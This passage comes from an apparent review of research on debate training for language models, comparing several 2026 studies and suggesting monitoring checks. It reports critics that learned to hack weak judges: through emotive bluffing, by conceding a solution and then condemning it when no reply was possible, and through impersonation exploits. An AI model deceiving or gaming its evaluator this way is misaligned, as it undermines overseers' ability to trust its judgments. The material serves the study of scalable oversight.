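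The generator learns from the last column. Against the bluffing critic it loses seven games in eight, but a right answer still scores higher than a wrong one, so training can still improve it. Against the overwhelming critic, every solution scores 0 and every critique scores 1, so neither player learns. That would explain a stall, but for accuracy to collapse, something must also favour wrong answers, for example if they withstand the critic's bluffs more often than right answers do.

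The main remedy was a word limit on critiques and rebuttals, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. Solutions and private reasoning had no limit. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and all three prevented the critic from taking over the game. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the generator's accuracy stayed stable.

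Kenton and colleagues warn that a short limit can keep the critic from explaining a subtle error clearly. Runs with different limits had similar peak accuracy, so their results give no estimate of this effect. A critic can often explain an error in a contest solution in a sentence or two. In one debate, the critic showed in fewer than 100 words that the generator's claimed minimum was impossible, because the equation behind it had only one real root and the problem required three. Explaining a flaw in a long research report or a large program might take pages, so the same limit could do more harm there.

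The default prompt told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it behaved the same way as a critic told to argue against every solution. The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the generator to give convincing wrong answers, it learned to solve the problems instead, because that won more debates.

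### Better answers in front of a worse judge

In *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on the harder problems from the MATH collection. Their weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. In the shorter game, the critic replied once to the generator's solution. In the longer game, the generator then answered and the critic replied again. With the weaker judge, both games led to accuracy between the levels reached by training with the judge alone and training with the true answers.

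However, the judge's agreement with the true answers dropped sharply after the first 50 steps of the longer game, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and to call the solution correct in its first turn but condemn it in its last, when the generator could no longer reply. Accuracy still kept rising. The invented bluffing critic would produce the same result, provided that right answers still won somewhat more often than wrong ones.

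Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, which give the critic no reward for honesty and let it speak last. They suggest penalising the critic when the generator can show that an objection is spurious, or having both players write their final statements at the same time. They have not tested either change and concede that new exploits might replace the old ones. The results come from one random seed, and the researchers put more effort into the debate prompts than into those for training without a critic.

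In both projects, accuracy rose above that of training with a weak judge alone, and critics learned to exploit the judge. The two teams disagree about whether the judge's verdicts stay reliable. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen could already solve most of the problems in the other experiment. They think this is why the other team weakened it by limiting each piece of reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and trained all the weights.

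Other differences could matter as much. A limit of 768 tokens allows a critique of more than 500 words, several times DeepMind's longest limit. The critic had the last word in the game that went worst for Wells and colleagues, while the generator had it in DeepMind's three-turn game. The strength of the judge also matters. When Wells and colleagues used Qwen itself, a stronger judge, it still came to reject more correct solutions, but more gradually. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

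### Whether the critic has to learn

A frozen critic would be simpler to run and could not learn to exploit the judge. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, however, frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train with the generator.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) suggests the opposite. The group sampled many solutions to each problem and many critiques of each solution, without training any weights. A weaker judge scored every pair, and the group used the scores to select the best option for each player. Suppose the judge scores solution 1 at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after three different critiques, and solution 2 at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. An ordinary critic picks a critique at random, so solution 1 has the higher average score, 0.67 to 0.63. An optimised critic picks the most damaging critique,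 so solution 2 wins by 0.6 to 0.3. This improves the choice if the critique that lowered solution 1 to 0.3 found a real error, and makes it worse if that critique misled the judge.

On 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, adding a critic generally made solutions more accurate. Optimising the critic as well made no significant difference. Arcadia Alignment treats this as inconclusive, because the estimates were noisy and the problems may have been too easy. Selection can also find only solutions the models already produce. In reinforcement learning, a generator has thousands of updates to find what a frozen critic misses, so training the critic too may become useful at a later stage than these experiments could test.

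A critic's usefulness also depends on the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debates without training and found that they succeed only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The second condition may be hard to meet, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in its title.

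DeepMind's critic seems to have met the first condition more easily than the second. It learned to mark solutions right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for that, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The rules may have made this harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flaw in the argument did not always mean the answer was wrong.

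### What debate does to variety

The DeepMind paper and its appendices do not measure how varied the solutions or critiques are, and Wells and colleagues track accuracy and the judge's errors. The closest figure to a measure of diversity is the share of outputs that impersonated the judge or critic. It shows that one exploit spread through the outputs of the policy trained without a critic, but the solutions containing that exploit could still have used many different methods.

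The repetitive, emphatic critiques are only indirect evidence of narrowing, because a critic can call every solution catastrophically flawed and still identify a different flaw each time. Kenton and colleagues report that late in training the critic had two main strategies, which were pointing out skipped steps or unsupported claims and quibbling over the wording of the problem. They don't give each strategy's share or a count from before training, so their description doesn't show how much variety the critic lost.

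If debate stops an exploit from taking over, it should also prevent the collapse that the exploit would cause. But it doesn't reward the generator for using more than one valid method, so the other causes of collapse remain. DeepMind's prompt told the generator that its reasoning had to be easy for the judge to follow, and debate might even add to collapse if familiar methods are easier to defend. If two equally correct methods start out equally common, but the more familiar one wins 90% of debates and the other wins 75%, the less familiar method falls from 50% of the outputs to about 5% at the optimum for a KL penalty of strength 0.05.

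It is better to measure the diversity of critiques across a set of solutions with different known errors, because good critiques of a solution with exactly one error will all name that error. The critiques sampled for each solution can then be sorted by kind of objection. If the set has four equally common kinds of error, a good critic should make about four kinds of objection. If 85% of its objections are about skipped steps and the other three kinds make up 5% each, the effective number of kinds is only 1.8. Training can then fail to reduce the generator's other errors, because the critic rarely objects to them. The measurement should also include the share of critiques that name the real error, because a critic can invent many different kinds of false objection.

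### Checking for a one-sided game

The generator's win rate should match its accuracy, not settle at 50%. With a perfect judge, a generator that is right 75% of the time wins 75% of its debates. If it wins only 40%, the judge must be rejecting at least 35 correct answers in every hundred debates. The win rate is easy to log, but to measure accuracy developers need a small set of problems with known answers, even if the main task has none.

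The generator's win rate can match its accuracy even when the judge makes serious errors. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge rejects 15 of these but accepts 15 of the 25 wrong ones. The generator wins 75 debates, the same as its number of right answers, although the judge accepts 60% of the wrong ones. The judge's overall accuracy can also mislead. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything and one that rejects everything are both 50% accurate. *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?* makes this point about judges who hear only one side, since they tend to agree with it. The log should therefore show the share of wrong answers accepted separately from the share of right answers rejected. A rise in the first suggests that the generator is exploiting the judge, and a rise in the second suggests that the critic is.

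Length gives an earlier warning. If critiques get longer or approach the word limit while more correct answers lose, the critic is probably winning by writing more. The length of the judge's replies is also worth logging. In DeepMind's run without a critic, they shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the judge's evaluation became more superficial.

Another test is to replace the real critique with an empty one, such as a confident claim that the solution contains a fatal error, with no details. If the judge rejects nearly as many correct answers as it did with the real critique, it is responding to tone. Tightening the word limit or letting the generator reply is then more likely to help than training the critic for longer.

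A steady win rate is consistent with either progress or a standstill, so Kenton and colleagues made a transfer table by playing each generator against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the generator for about the first 40%. After that, neither made consistent progress, and they saw no clear cycling. But the opponents were only 5% of the run apart, so the table could have missed a slower cycle. Playing the final critic against generators from much earlier in the run would show whether it still catches the errors it once learned to find.
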